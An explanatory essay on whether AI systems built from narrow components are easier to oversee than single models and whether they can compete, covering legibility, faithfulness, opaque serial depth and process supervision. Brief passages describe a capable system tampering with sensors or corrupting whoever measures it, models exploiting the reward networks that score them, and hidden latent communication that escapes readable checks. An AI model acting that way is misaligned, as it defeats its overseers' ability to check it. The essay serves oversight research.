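# Building AI systems from narrow models and tools: are they easier to understand, and can they compete?

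## Composite systems, single models and what legibility means

Here, a composite system is an AI system whose models, tools or program steps pass their outputs to one another. A single model is one neural network that does the whole task, whether or not it writes out its reasoning or uses tools along the way. The distinction matters for safety because nobody can yet fully explain why a large network gave a particular answer by examining its internals, whereas anyone can read a search query or table that one part of a system sends to the next. Some researchers therefore favour building AI from narrow components, meaning models or tools that each do one bounded job and could not do the whole task alone. Others expect single networks to outperform composite systems, or think that a network that reasons in writing is already readable enough.

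### From weights to scaffolds

A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training. A large model has billions of them. The network processes text through a stack of layers, multiplying and adding numbers at each one. The intermediate results at each layer are called activations, and they differ with every input. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run through the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token, and the model then runs again on the lengthened text. If the model writes out its working before the answer, that working is called a chain of thought, and it consists of tokens like any other output.

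End-to-end training adjusts all parts of a system together to improve the final result, without separate targets for the intermediate steps. Within a single network, this is routinely done with backpropagation, an algorithm that works backward through the layers to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the final error. It only works if every step responds smoothly to small changes, and a search query doesn't, because a word like "cough" can't be changed by one percent. Systems with separate components therefore need other tuning methods. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) surveys these methods. One alternative is reinforcement learning, which rewards a whole run by its outcome. A developer can use it to train a composite system on its final score alone, but the reward then doesn't require messages between the parts to keep their plain meaning.

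A language model by itself only outputs tokens. To use a calculator, it makes a tool call by writing a line in an agreed format. A surrounding program, called a scaffold or harness, recognises the line, runs the calculator and adds the result to the model's input. In *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, the scaffold consists of the fixed instructions that precede every request, the code that routes tool calls, the code that extracts the final answer from the output, and any supporting infrastructure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

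### One question, two ways of answering it

Suppose a patient asks how much more often people get a dry cough on a certain blood-pressure drug than on a dummy pill. (The drug and every figure in the example are invented.)

A single model that answers at once replies, "About 5 more people in every 100." An overseer, meaning anyone whose job is to check the system, can read the question and the reply, but there are only weights and activations between them. The reply would look the same whether the model recalled a clinical trial, blended half-remembered web pages or produced a typical figure for drugs of this sort.

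Now let a chain of four components do the work.

| Step | What it hands on | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A query and a passage from a trial report | Why this report ranked above the others |
| Extraction | A table: cough in 84 of 1,200 patients on the drug and 24 of 1,200 on the dummy pill | How the extraction model picked those cells |
| Calculation | 84/1,200 − 24/1,200 = 0.07 − 0.02 = 0.05 | Nothing |
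| Write-up | "About 5 more people in every 100" | Whether the writing model used the 0.05 |

The patient gets the same sentence, but the overseer gets much more information and can compare the table with the passage to check whether the extraction model copied the headache row by mistake. An interface is a point where one component passes its output to the next. An intermediate artifact is anything readable that the system produces along the way, such as the query, the table or the sum.

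Evidence that people can read may still be poor. *LABEL* (2026), a study of drug knowledge in language models, added retrieved passages to questions about when a patient must not take a drug. A passage that named the disease raised accuracy by 14.2 points, averaged over three small models. A passage that didn't mention the disease lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, because the models more often declined to answer. An overseer can at least read the passage and see that the disease is missing, which isn't possible when a single model gives only its answer.

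### Three designs that go by one name

*Compound AI Systems Optimization* groups pipelines, language model programs and multi-agent systems under one label. This suits a survey of tuning methods, but it hides differences that matter a lot for legibility.

In a fixed pipeline of narrow components, a programmer decides the order of work in advance and no component could do the job alone. A search index cannot write to the patient, for example, and an extraction model that has learned only to find counts in trial tables has no other knowledge of the drug to answer from. The messages between components must therefore contain the information the answer depends on. Many pipelines that look modular are less strict. *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) describes the usual retrieval workflow, in which a retriever finds relevant sources and a language model uses them to answer. That language model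 could often have answered without them.

In a team of general models, by contrast, a developer gives several copies of one capable model the roles of researcher, statistician and editor, and lets them exchange messages. Any of them could answer the patient on its own, so the table that the "statistician" sends may have little influence on what the "editor" writes. Much of the recent evidence on composite systems comes from teams like this, and applying it to narrow pipelines requires further argument.

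The remaining design is one general model that calls tools. The model acts as the orchestrator, the component that decides what the others do. It chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Most people now use "AI agent" to mean such a model together with its scaffold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt over several steps and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. This design counts here as a single model because one network does the whole task, even though its log for the drug question might match the pipeline's line for line. The model may still skip the search on the next question.

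### Legibility, faithfulness and accuracy

Legibility is how well a competent person, with reasonable effort, can tell from the available record what a system did and why. Researchers often use the word more narrowly. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score "legibility", which is whether a person can read and follow the text, separately from "coverage", which is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same output. Both scores run from 0 to 4. A chain of thought in the wrong language scores 0 on legibility but can still score 4 on coverage. Legibility in the broader sense requires both properties. A log of the drug chain that left out the table and the sum would be easy to follow but would explain little about how the system reached its answer.

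*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines legible reasoning as reasoning that is clear and easy to check. It divides checking into completeness (the checker accepts correct solutions) and soundness (the checker rejects wrong ones, including those a model wrote to fool it). This definition doesn't cover how the model arrived at its solution. The broader definition does, because it includes the "why", and so it also involves faithfulness.

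An artifact is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the result. The writing model in the drug chain might ignore the calculator and give a figure from memory that happens to be right, 5 in 100. The log would still be readable, but it would wrongly suggest that the figure came from the calculator. A simple test is to change the 0.05 at the interface to 0.08. If the patient still reads "5 more people in every 100", the writing model didn't use the number it was given. The faithfulness metrics in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) rest on the same idea, the degree to which a model uses its stated reasoning. Such tests have to be indirect because, as Emmons and colleagues point out, nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text.

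An answer can be wrong even when the reasoning behind it is legible and faithful. If the trial enrolled only young men and the patient is a woman of seventy, every step may be readable and faithful and the answer still wrong for her. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging individual chains of thought, counts flawed reasoning as faithful if the model really followed it, and correct reasoning as unfaithful if the model chose its answer first and wrote the justification afterwards. Legibility can also fall as accuracy rises. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics for correct answers alone, its accuracy rose but its solutions became harder for people to check in limited time.

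Readable steps also don't show how much each one affects the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model many times from each step of its reasoning and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, the model reconsidered a possible error in two similar-looking steps. One left the chance of reaching that answer unchanged, while the other, which uncovered a sign error in the position of a point, raised it from about 52 to about 94 percent.

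### Opaque serial depth

A person can inspect only the readable parts of a computation, so it helps to know how much work a system can do between one readable point and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure that treats the whole computation as a circuit of elementary operations, each on at most two numbers. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one readable point to another that passes through no other readable point. Operations add to the depth only if they must run one after another, so running more of them in parallel doesn't increase it. The strict definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is rarely feasible, so in practice people compute an upper bound.

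Their toy case is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. A unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple cut-off function, which takes 2 steps. A unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by weights at once (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the cut-off (1 step), for a total of 4 steps. The output unit multiplies and adds in the same way, which takes 3 steps. The depth of the network is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

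Suppose all four components of the drug chain were networks, each with a depth of 5,000 per forward pass. If they pass text to each other, every opaque path ends at the next readable token, and the depth of the whole system is 5,000. If they pass activations instead, which is called latent communication, a path can run through all four, and the depth is 20,000. In general, for component depths d₁ to dₙ, the system's depth is max(d₁, …, dₙ) with readable handovers and d₁ + … + dₙ with opaque ones. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) applies this to groups of communicating agents. The depth stays at that of one forward pass if the agents communicate in text, but adds up along the longest chain if their messages are opaque. The paper treats human users, and computers that the model reaches through tool calls, as outside the system, so a network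 behind a tool call would presumably not be counted either.

The measure gives composite systems no advantage over a single model that reasons in writing, because each token of a chain of thought is also a readable point. Both answers to the patient, the immediate reply and the chain of thought, have the same depth of one forward pass, although the chain does far more work in sequence, with readable points along the way. Low opaque depth limits how much hidden step-by-step reasoning a system can do, but the visible part may still not explain anything.

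A model's measured depth also depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the reasoning from an intermediate state alone, and whether training pushed that state towards human language. Sheffield and colleagues prefer a rule that developers can apply before training starts, though it counts text as readable even if it later turns to gibberish. The choice can matter more than every other factor. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), one model has either 28.6 times or 1.1 times the depth of its closest relative, depending on whether its intermediate state counts as readable.

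### What a fair contest holds equal

A fair comparison between a composite system and a single model gives both the same task, the same date, the same compute and the same tools. Published comparisons often miss at least one of these. *DrugRAG* (2025) added a three-step search for drug information to unchanged models and tested them on 141 questions in the style of pharmacy licensing exams. With the search, the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from 46 to 67 percent. GPT-5 scored 92 percent without it. Neither result is much evidence about whether composite systems can compete, because the comparison with Llama alone gives only one side the search tool, and the comparison with GPT-5 sets a small model against a much stronger one from a year later.

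The choice of task can decide the outcome too. A retrieval pipeline in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) gained 6.6 percent on the hardest of five medical exam sets and nothing on three where the bare model already did comparatively well. Compute is harder to equalise. In *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026) built assemblies that came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of single models' accuracy while cutting delay by up to 60 percent and cost by up to 71 percent. The single models win on accuracy alone, but the assemblies might win at a fixed budget. A team of models that exchanges dozens of messages also uses many times the compute of one reply, so the single model it is compared with should be allowed to reason for longer or try several times. And if the pipeline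 has a search engine and a calculator, the single model needs them as well, so the comparison that matters most is with a general model that calls tools.

On those terms, the disagreement comes down to empirical questions. Does a composite system's result depend on the messages between its components? When the record of a failed run is thousands of lines long, can an overseer with limited time find the component and the step that caused the failure, a task researchers call failure attribution? Is a single model's written reasoning already good enough for the purpose? How much performance does a developer give up by requiring components to communicate in text when they could exchange activations? And do composite systems match the best single models on the hardest tasks, or only on tasks that divide as easily as the drug question?

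## The case for building AI from narrow parts

Most advocates of composite systems accept that large networks may stay opaque. They propose confining each opaque network to a component with a known job, known inputs and an output that people can check. Some care mainly about safety and others about cost or ease of repair, and these goals can lead to different designs.

### Comprehensive AI Services

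*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gave the fullest early statement of the view. Drexler wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, when researchers studying AI risk usually pictured advanced AI as one agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to become more capable. He started from the services AI companies already supplied, such as translation, speech recognition and search. He proposed that general intelligence could arrive as a growing collection of such services, including the service of developing new ones, and called this Comprehensive AI Services.

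Each service has a bounded task. A translation system, for example, receives a text, returns a translation, and stops. Knowledge of history or chemistry may improve the translation without expanding the system's task. Drexler asks for narrow tasks but allows broad knowledge, so some of his services wouldn't count as narrow components in the strict sense.

Developers also limit each service's resources by deciding what data, memory and computing time it gets. A component can't pass on information that was missing from its training and inputs, even if its messages are in a code that nobody can read. Drexler adds that pressure to cut costs will remove skills a job doesn't need. A component that can call an efficient calculator during training will tend not to learn arithmetic itself, so every calculation will be visible as a call. An overseer could learn a good deal from a system's calls alone.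 A system that organises food production can be expected to use services for preparing and delivering food, but a call to one for synthesising neurotoxins should set off an alarm, whatever is happening inside the network.

In Drexler's account, general ability belongs to the whole collection of services. He imagines a map on which similar tasks lie close together. The system represents each task and each service as a long list of numbers, and it sends a new task to the services whose lists are nearest to the task's own. If no service is near enough, the task goes to a slower service that trains a new model for it. If that fails, it goes to an even slower service that does AI research. Each service covers a patch of the map, and the system is general if its existing services and the new ones it can make leave no lasting gaps.

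Drexler expects this because of the division of labour. Organic chemistry and financial management have little in common, so people learn them separately and companies coordinate the specialists. He argues that a single network doing all the work of a company would have to contain the same divisions, but nobody could see them. He cites a translation network in which thousands of small subnetworks came to specialise in different aspects of text, although nobody assigned them these specialities. This is decent evidence that specialisation is useful. It fits less well with the claim that specialisation makes systems easier to understand, because the specialities arose inside one network, through training on the final result, and Drexler himself calls them peculiar.

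He accepts end-to-end training inside a component but doubts that it could produce a whole general system, because he can't see which inputs and which objective would teach one network both witty conversation and skilful driving. A network trained only on road data may also miss events that are rare there, such as a child chasing a ball, which a model of human behaviour trained on broader data would have learned about.

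Language models have weakened this part of the case. A single network, trained mostly to predict text, can now converse, translate and write programs. After GPT-4's release in 2023, Drexler granted that such models show how one system can have broad abilities, and that general agents may be easier to achieve than he had thought. His revised version still divides work among focused roles, but a general model can fill many of them through instructions and further training. A model that deals with the user can interpret the request and coordinate the others. He still considers a single powerful agent riskier and harder to build than an equally capable organisation of task-focused ones.

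Replacing narrow models with language models weakens the argument more than the restatement suggests. In the 2019 version, a component couldn't reveal or use what it had never learned, and this guarantee held without anyone having to inspect the component. A language model trained on much of the web has few such gaps in its knowledge, and only its instructions keep it in its role. Developers can still withhold memory, tools and case files, and they can have differently trained models check one another. These measures limit what a component can access, but they give developers little information about what it computed.

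Drexler also warned that the services model is not safe by default, because cheap, capable services could help people build dangerous agents, empower malicious users, and interact in ways that make the collection behave like an agent nobody designed. He expected somebody to build a self-directed system eventually unless others actively prevented it.

### Supervising the process

Drexler's services have clear roles, but a developer may train each of them on results alone. In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, which developed the research assistant Elicit, argue that people should also supervise how a system reaches its results. They call a system process-based if it follows steps that people understand and supervise directly, and outcome-based if training makes whatever changes raise its final score.

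People already trust many things because of the process behind them. Engineers had never watched the James Webb Space Telescope unfold in space, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan that joined them. Most AI systems would fall between the two extremes, and the essay places several designs for the same task along the spectrum.

| Task | Process-based | In between | Outcome-based |
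|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Separate models learn from people how to write queries, pick extracts and summarise | The same chain, but the query model learns whatever leads to highly rated answers | One network learns to map questions to answers |
| Ranking search results | Separate models judge points such as the author's expertise | User ratings set the weight of each point | User ratings shape the whole ranking network |
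| Advising a business | The system imitates decisions that a well-equipped supervisor approves in advance | A prediction of long-term results decides between approved options | The system learns from business returns |

A system's place on the spectrum depends on how its developers train it, so a diagram of its parts can mislead. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi, has three networks. One turns an observation into a "state", one predicts the next state after a move, and one estimates how good a state is and which moves to consider. The networks learn together to maximise reward, so a "state" has to contain only what helps choose winning moves. It need not match anything a player would recognise, even though a diagram of the networks suggests a world model that somebody could inspect.

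Stuhlmüller and Byun base their case on tasks that lack outcomes usable for training. Nobody can train a forecaster on thousands of thirty-year predictions, because the results come too late, and much of policy and theoretical research has the same problem. If developers can break such a task into short steps that each make sense alone, people can demonstrate the steps and correct them. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a system could look for studies, check whether each had participants similar to that person and a low risk of bias, discard those that fail either check, and summarise the rest. Much of their case depends on whether tasks can be reduced to short steps, which they call the fundamental problem.

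The essay's next premise is that strong systems will exploit whatever measure of success people give them. A measure can capture whether things seem good, but only imperfectly whether they are good. A sufficiently capable system may find it easier to tamper with the sensors, or corrupt the institution that does the measuring, than to do the job. If people understand each component's role and have sound reasons to think it fills that role, and if little computation is hidden, the system has fewer places to develop such a scheme. The essay calls this safety by construction, which claims too much. The protection depends on components doing what their roles describe, and whether breaking reasoning into steps makes it more faithful is an empirical question.

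The third premise is that end-to-end training creates lock-in. If a team starts with a sensible division of work and then switches to end-to-end training, the final score goes up, but after a while the parts no longer mean anything on their own. Going back would mean accepting a worse score. Stuhlmüller and Byun suggest that a process-based system could resist this drift if one component proposed changes, with reasons, and another rejected any that blurred the components' roles. They concede that this applies only to individual systems and requires a fairly sharp distinction between clear and unclear roles.

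A reader of the essay asked why the people running a system would install such a check when they are under pressure to raise the score, and offered reuse as a more plausible source of resistance. A maker of robot arms could train one network to turn images directly into movements. But it would probably be cheaper to join ready-made vision and action networks through a shared description of objects, because the cost of training them would be spread across many other products. On this view, readable interfaces would survive as a by-product of saving money, and only while training costs much more than running the system.

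Stuhlmüller and Byun called for early work on process-based systems, because if trouble with advanced AI later persuades people to prefer supervised processes, someone must already know how to build good ones. They thought it was undecided which approach would prevail, and they admitted that end-to-end systems had already displaced structured ones in vision and language, a pattern known as the bitter lesson. They would accept systems that were largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome training.

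Ivan Vendrov disputed a central part of this case, arguing that if he knows what outcome a system was optimised for, and in what environment, he can probably predict its behaviour and failures better than those of an equally good system made of thousands of lines of hand-written code. Developers can also search automatically for inputs that break a trained network, and then guard against them. Human attention is scarce, so it may be better used to specify the outcome well than to refine a complicated process.

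His point is strong when the environment is familiar and people can measure the outcome, but nobody can measure the outcome of the tasks in the first premise. A training objective is also a poor guide to behaviour in conditions that training didn't cover, since networks with equal training scores may act differently there. Automated searches for inputs that cause failures work on components as well as on whole systems, and it helps that the tester knows what each component should return. None of this shows that a process with a thousand steps stays understandable, which depends on the tools people have for reading it. Ought later built one such tool.

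### Iterated Decomposition

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) describe a routine for building process-based systems. A developer roughly divides the task into steps, runs it on examples with known answers, finds the step that caused each failure, repairs or subdivides that step, and repeats. Their tool, the Interactive Composition Explorer, records the inputs, outputs and code of every step and displays them as a tree that the developer can open branch by branch. They designed it for runs with hundreds or thousands of language model calls.

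The tasks came from reviewing medical literature. Given a paper on a randomised trial, the system had to determine whether the trial used a placebo and, if so, what the placebo was. It also had to list the experiments and the groups of patients, and report how well each group kept to its treatment. The team then tried the design for the questions about keeping to treatment on papers about language technology. The baseline was the method Elicit used at the time, in which a small ranking model picked the paragraph most relevant to the question and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 used it to answer.

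| Task | Test items | Baseline | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| List the experiments | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| List the patient groups | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did patients keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions on language-technology papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The team could trace the system's errors to particular components. The baseline misjudged 14 trials on whether they used a placebo, and all 14 had. In ten, the ranking model had picked a paragraph with no sign of a placebo. In the other four, the paragraph mentioned it, but the language model failed to draw the conclusion. On treatment adherence, the developers replaced only the ranking step with perfect selection, and accuracy rose from 53 to 77 percent. They could then tell how much of the problem lay in finding the passage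 and how much in answering from it. This test was possible because the two steps were separate, which they would not be in a single network.

The developers also used the traces to correct their beliefs about the system. To improve its answers about placebos, they had combined two methods. The first identified each patient group and looked for a placebo group, while the second asked the question of every paragraph and pooled the answers. The traces showed that almost all the improvement came from the second method. Whenever the first method found a likely placebo group, it also found that patients might be able to tell which group they were in, so it returned "unclear". If the developers had seen only the final answers, they might have credited the wrong method.

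This also gives some support to Vendrov's worry. The people who designed the process misjudged which part of it worked until they had a purpose-built debugger. Extra steps didn't always help. Adding a stage after an improved selection step to re-read the selected paragraphs and discard superfluous ones lowered accuracy from 78 to 70 percent on patient groups and from 61 to 54 percent on adherence.

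The results are thin evidence that composite systems can compete. On placebo descriptions, the gain was from 5 correct to 13, out of only 20 papers. The baseline was already a two-step pipeline, so most of the comparisons were between a better composite system and a worse one. The test closest to a single model put the paper itself in the prompt, and it scored 69 percent on whether there was a placebo and 30 percent on what it was. A few keyword rules, such as looking for "placebo" or "open-label", scored 94 percent on the first question and 10 percent on the second. The language model was also weak by later standards, and much of the improvement came from finding the right passages in a long paper for it.

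More fundamentally, the work does not match the argument it was meant to support. The supervisor was a developer who, as Reppert and colleagues state, always had the correct answer and so knew where to look. The case for supervising process is strongest where nobody has the answer, and an overseer would have to spot a bad step without first knowing that the result was bad.

The team wrote that composition "may need workflow support and infrastructure to remain competitive", and they expected outcome-based training to perform better without that support. The missing pieces they listed include tools for tracing a wrong result to its source more quickly, versions of those tools that language models can operate, and ways to make long chains of calls cheaper. They hoped that people could always understand in principle how a system solved a task, even if machines eventually did nearly all the decomposing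 and supervising.

### Rewarding steps in mathematics

Process supervision had its best-known success in mathematics, where people can judge a step with some confidence. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used word problems to compare feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer. According to Reppert and colleagues, feedback on steps made the reasoning more correct and easier to interpret, but required more labelling.

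Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI took the idea much further in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a model. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, a network that scores solutions, and trained a second reward model only on whether final answers were correct. A language model then wrote many solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and each reward model selected the solution it scored highest. The reward model trained on steps selected a correct solution 78 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the one trained on final answers. In this experiment, step-level supervision improved performance rather than reducing it, which supports Ought's argument.

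Developers of later reasoning models mostly rewarded correct final answers rather than individual reasoning steps, as far as they have disclosed their methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, by using simple rules to check final answers and rewarding the model for getting them right. DeepSeek's report lists reward models for steps among the attempts that didn't work out. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and they warned that a model in training learns to exploit a network that scores it. Comparing an answer with a key takes little compute and is a check that is difficult to fool. It also lets the model write whatever reasoning leads to the answer.

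Even at its height, the method only partly supported the case for narrow parts. One general model wrote each solution from start to finish, and people supervised the text it produced. The labels also rewarded steps for being correct, and a correct step may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Engineering and cost

Many engineers build composite systems for reasons other than these safety concerns. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems* that improving a system is often quicker than training a better model. They imagine a model that solves 30 percent of programming-contest problems. Tripling its training budget might raise that to 35 percent, while a system that draws many attempts from the original model and tests each one might reach 80 percent. The figures are illustrative, but the paper cites AlphaCode, a DeepMind system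 that worked similarly. A system can also look up facts newer than its model's training data, filter outputs, enforce access rights and use more or less computation depending on the application's budget. Several of the paper's authors worked at Databricks, which sells tools for building such systems.

These are good reasons to put a program around a model, but weaker reasons to make the parts narrow, because they all apply to a single general model with a search tool and a test suite. Sampling a model a thousand times and keeping the attempt that passes the tests also doesn't show an overseer how the model produced that attempt.

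The cost argument favours narrower parts. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) observe that most of an agent's calls to its language model are for repetitive, limited tasks, such as extracting a field or filling in a tool call. They argue that models with fewer than about 10 billion weights can handle most of this work after some specialised training, and that serving a 7-billion-weight model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one of 70 to 175 billion. They estimate that small models could take over 40 to 70 percent of the calls in three open-source agents, and would keep a large model for the rest.

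The paper states a position, and its figures for the share of calls that small models could take over are the authors' estimates, not measurements of rebuilt agents. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells the chips that run models of every size and gains if cheap agents spread widely. The proposal has mixed effects on legibility. A small model trained to extract counts from tables is much closer to the components in Drexler's 2019 picture than a general model that plays the same role. Its weights are still unreadable, however, and if a large model keeps the hard 30 to 60 percent of the calls, it will probably make the decisions an overseer most wants to follow.

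In practice, developers appear to rely on tight control more than on narrow components. *Measuring Agents in Production* (December 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 deployments in depth. It found that 68 percent of the deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74 percent depended mainly on people to evaluate the output. Developers kept runs short and watched them closely because they needed reliability. They mostly built their systems from general models, and about 70 percent relied on prompting off-the-shelf models without adjusting their weights. Agents have become much more capable since, so the ten-step limit may already have loosened.

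## The case that end-to-end training overtakes pipelines

Developers who build agents from general models are following a pattern that predates language models. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation far outperform methods built on human knowledge of a task.

His explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Over the few years of a research project, available computing power looks roughly fixed, so the quickest way to improve a system is to put more human knowledge into it. Over a slightly longer period, much more computing power becomes available, and the systems that gain most are those that can use it to search through many possibilities or learn from data. Hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to use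 the extra computing power.

Sutton gives examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. The machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models that did far more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

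A pipeline also encodes human knowledge, because its designer decides how to divide the task. Sutton's warning against "building in how we think we think" applies directly to Ought's method, in which a developer breaks a medical question into the steps a careful reviewer would take.

However, this history doesn't support a general rule against composite systems. Every field on Sutton's list has a clear score that is easy to compute, such as games won or words recognised, and Ought was most concerned with tasks that have no such score. The winning Go systems were also composite, since they combined neural networks with a separate, hand-written search program. The methods that lost relied on human advice about good play or human theories of sound and images. Sutton allows that vision networks still keep some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across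 a whole image.

### From tools to agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay Gwern Branwen first published in 2016, makes an argument related to Sutton's, but about which systems people will choose rather than how researchers build them. He traces the idea of a tool AI to Holden Karnofsky in 2011. A tool AI computes an answer and displays it for a person to act on, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent AI carries out the action itself.

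Branwen's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision, infinitely fast software would only double the speed of decisions. The better the software gets, the more performance the system loses by keeping the person. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, the human partners at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

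This argument counts more against live human approval than against readable messages. A person who approves every step may add minutes to each one, while having the system write the step out usually adds seconds. Developers could therefore drop live approval to stay competitive and still keep a record for people to read afterwards.

Branwen also argues that agents will be better at working things out. The methods that train a system to act can train it to choose which data to study, which parts of an input to examine closely, how long to compute and when to consult a database. These choices help even when the only aim is to learn something. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the result is clear often needs a fraction of the patients of a fixed-size trial. He adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only communicating, so the best agent must be at least as good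 as the best tool.

The same reasoning would apply to pipelines, since a large enough network could carry out every step of a pipeline internally. But this only shows that such a network could exist. Whether training finds it depends on data and compute, and Branwen's own proof similarly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also leaves out the value of being able to check the work. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

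### The objections to Drexler

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a historical argument against Comprehensive AI Services in his summary of Drexler's report. Vision and language had both moved to end-to-end training, and robotics seemed to be following. He agreed that services would come first, because structured approaches tend to be ready sooner and need less compute, but he expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. Drexler had heard this objection often enough to answer it in the report. According to Shah, part of the answer was that strong optimisation for one task favours specialised machinery, just as engineers design a racing car for speed and a bus for passengers.

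Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He doubted that many complex tasks divide cleanly. For example, while writing his comments he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the essay.

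Ngo accepted modular AI but objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, each module's role and how it connects to the others. He expected this to be "very uncompetitive compared with learning them in an unconstrained way". He argued that people aren't clever enough to know what the best internal structures look like. Without that requirement, the term "service" is no longer useful for safety, because each lobe of a human brain would count as a service.

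Ngo also raised a problem with the orchestrator, the component that combines the others. To assemble services for a new task, it needs broad knowledge of the world and the ability to plan over long periods. That makes it much like the general agent that Drexler hoped to avoid, with powerful services it can use. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to divide the orchestrator into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether the divided version could compete.

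Ngo also thought that if many services need similar abilities, merging them into one system would probably be more efficient, and that a system that picked up new tasks quickly wouldn't need constant retraining. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 forum post, makes a similar argument with figures. It notes that the 2019 report left out foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt cheaply to many jobs. Suppose each task in the economy needs its own model, and each model costs $1 trillion to train. A hundred tasks would then cost $100 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all hundred cost about $1.1 trillion. The figures are invented, but the advantage grows with every task that shares the general model. Building Drexler's racing car and bus separately would be cheaper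 only if most of the engineering for one couldn't be reused for the other.

### What joint training does to an interface

An invented example illustrates Ngo's point about interfaces. A first model reads a report on a drug trial and passes a single yes or no to a second model, which answers a user's question. Users ask whether the trial was randomised (X) 30 percent of the time and whether it included anyone over 65 (Y) 70 percent of the time. X and Y are each true of half of all reports, independently of each other. The first model sees both facts but not the question. When the second model lacks the fact it needs, it guesses and is right half the time.

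Suppose the designer reserves the slot between the models for X, because a statistician would check randomisation first. The system correctly answers all of the 30% of questions that are about X and half of the 70% that are about Y, so its accuracy is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. If the designer instead trains both models together and rewards only correct answers, they learn to pass Y, and accuracy rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

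The label in the log stays the same because it is part of the surrounding program, which training doesn't change. An overseer still reads "randomised: yes", but the "yes" is now the answer to a different question. Since the two facts are independent, the entry is right about randomisation only half the time.

| Arrangement | What the slot holds | Accuracy | Is the label right? |
|---|---|---|---|
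| The designer fixes the slot as X | X | 65% | Yes |
| Both models train together | Y | 85% | No |
| The designer counts the questions and redefines the slot as Y | Y | 85% | Yes |
| The designer adds a second slot and fixes one for each fact | X and Y | 100% | Yes |

Joint training might equally well settle on the opposite of Y, with the second model learning to reverse it, and still score 85 percent. If users asked about both facts equally often, a message giving X, a message giving Y, and a message saying whether both were true would all score 75 percent. The score would then not favor the message that matched the label.

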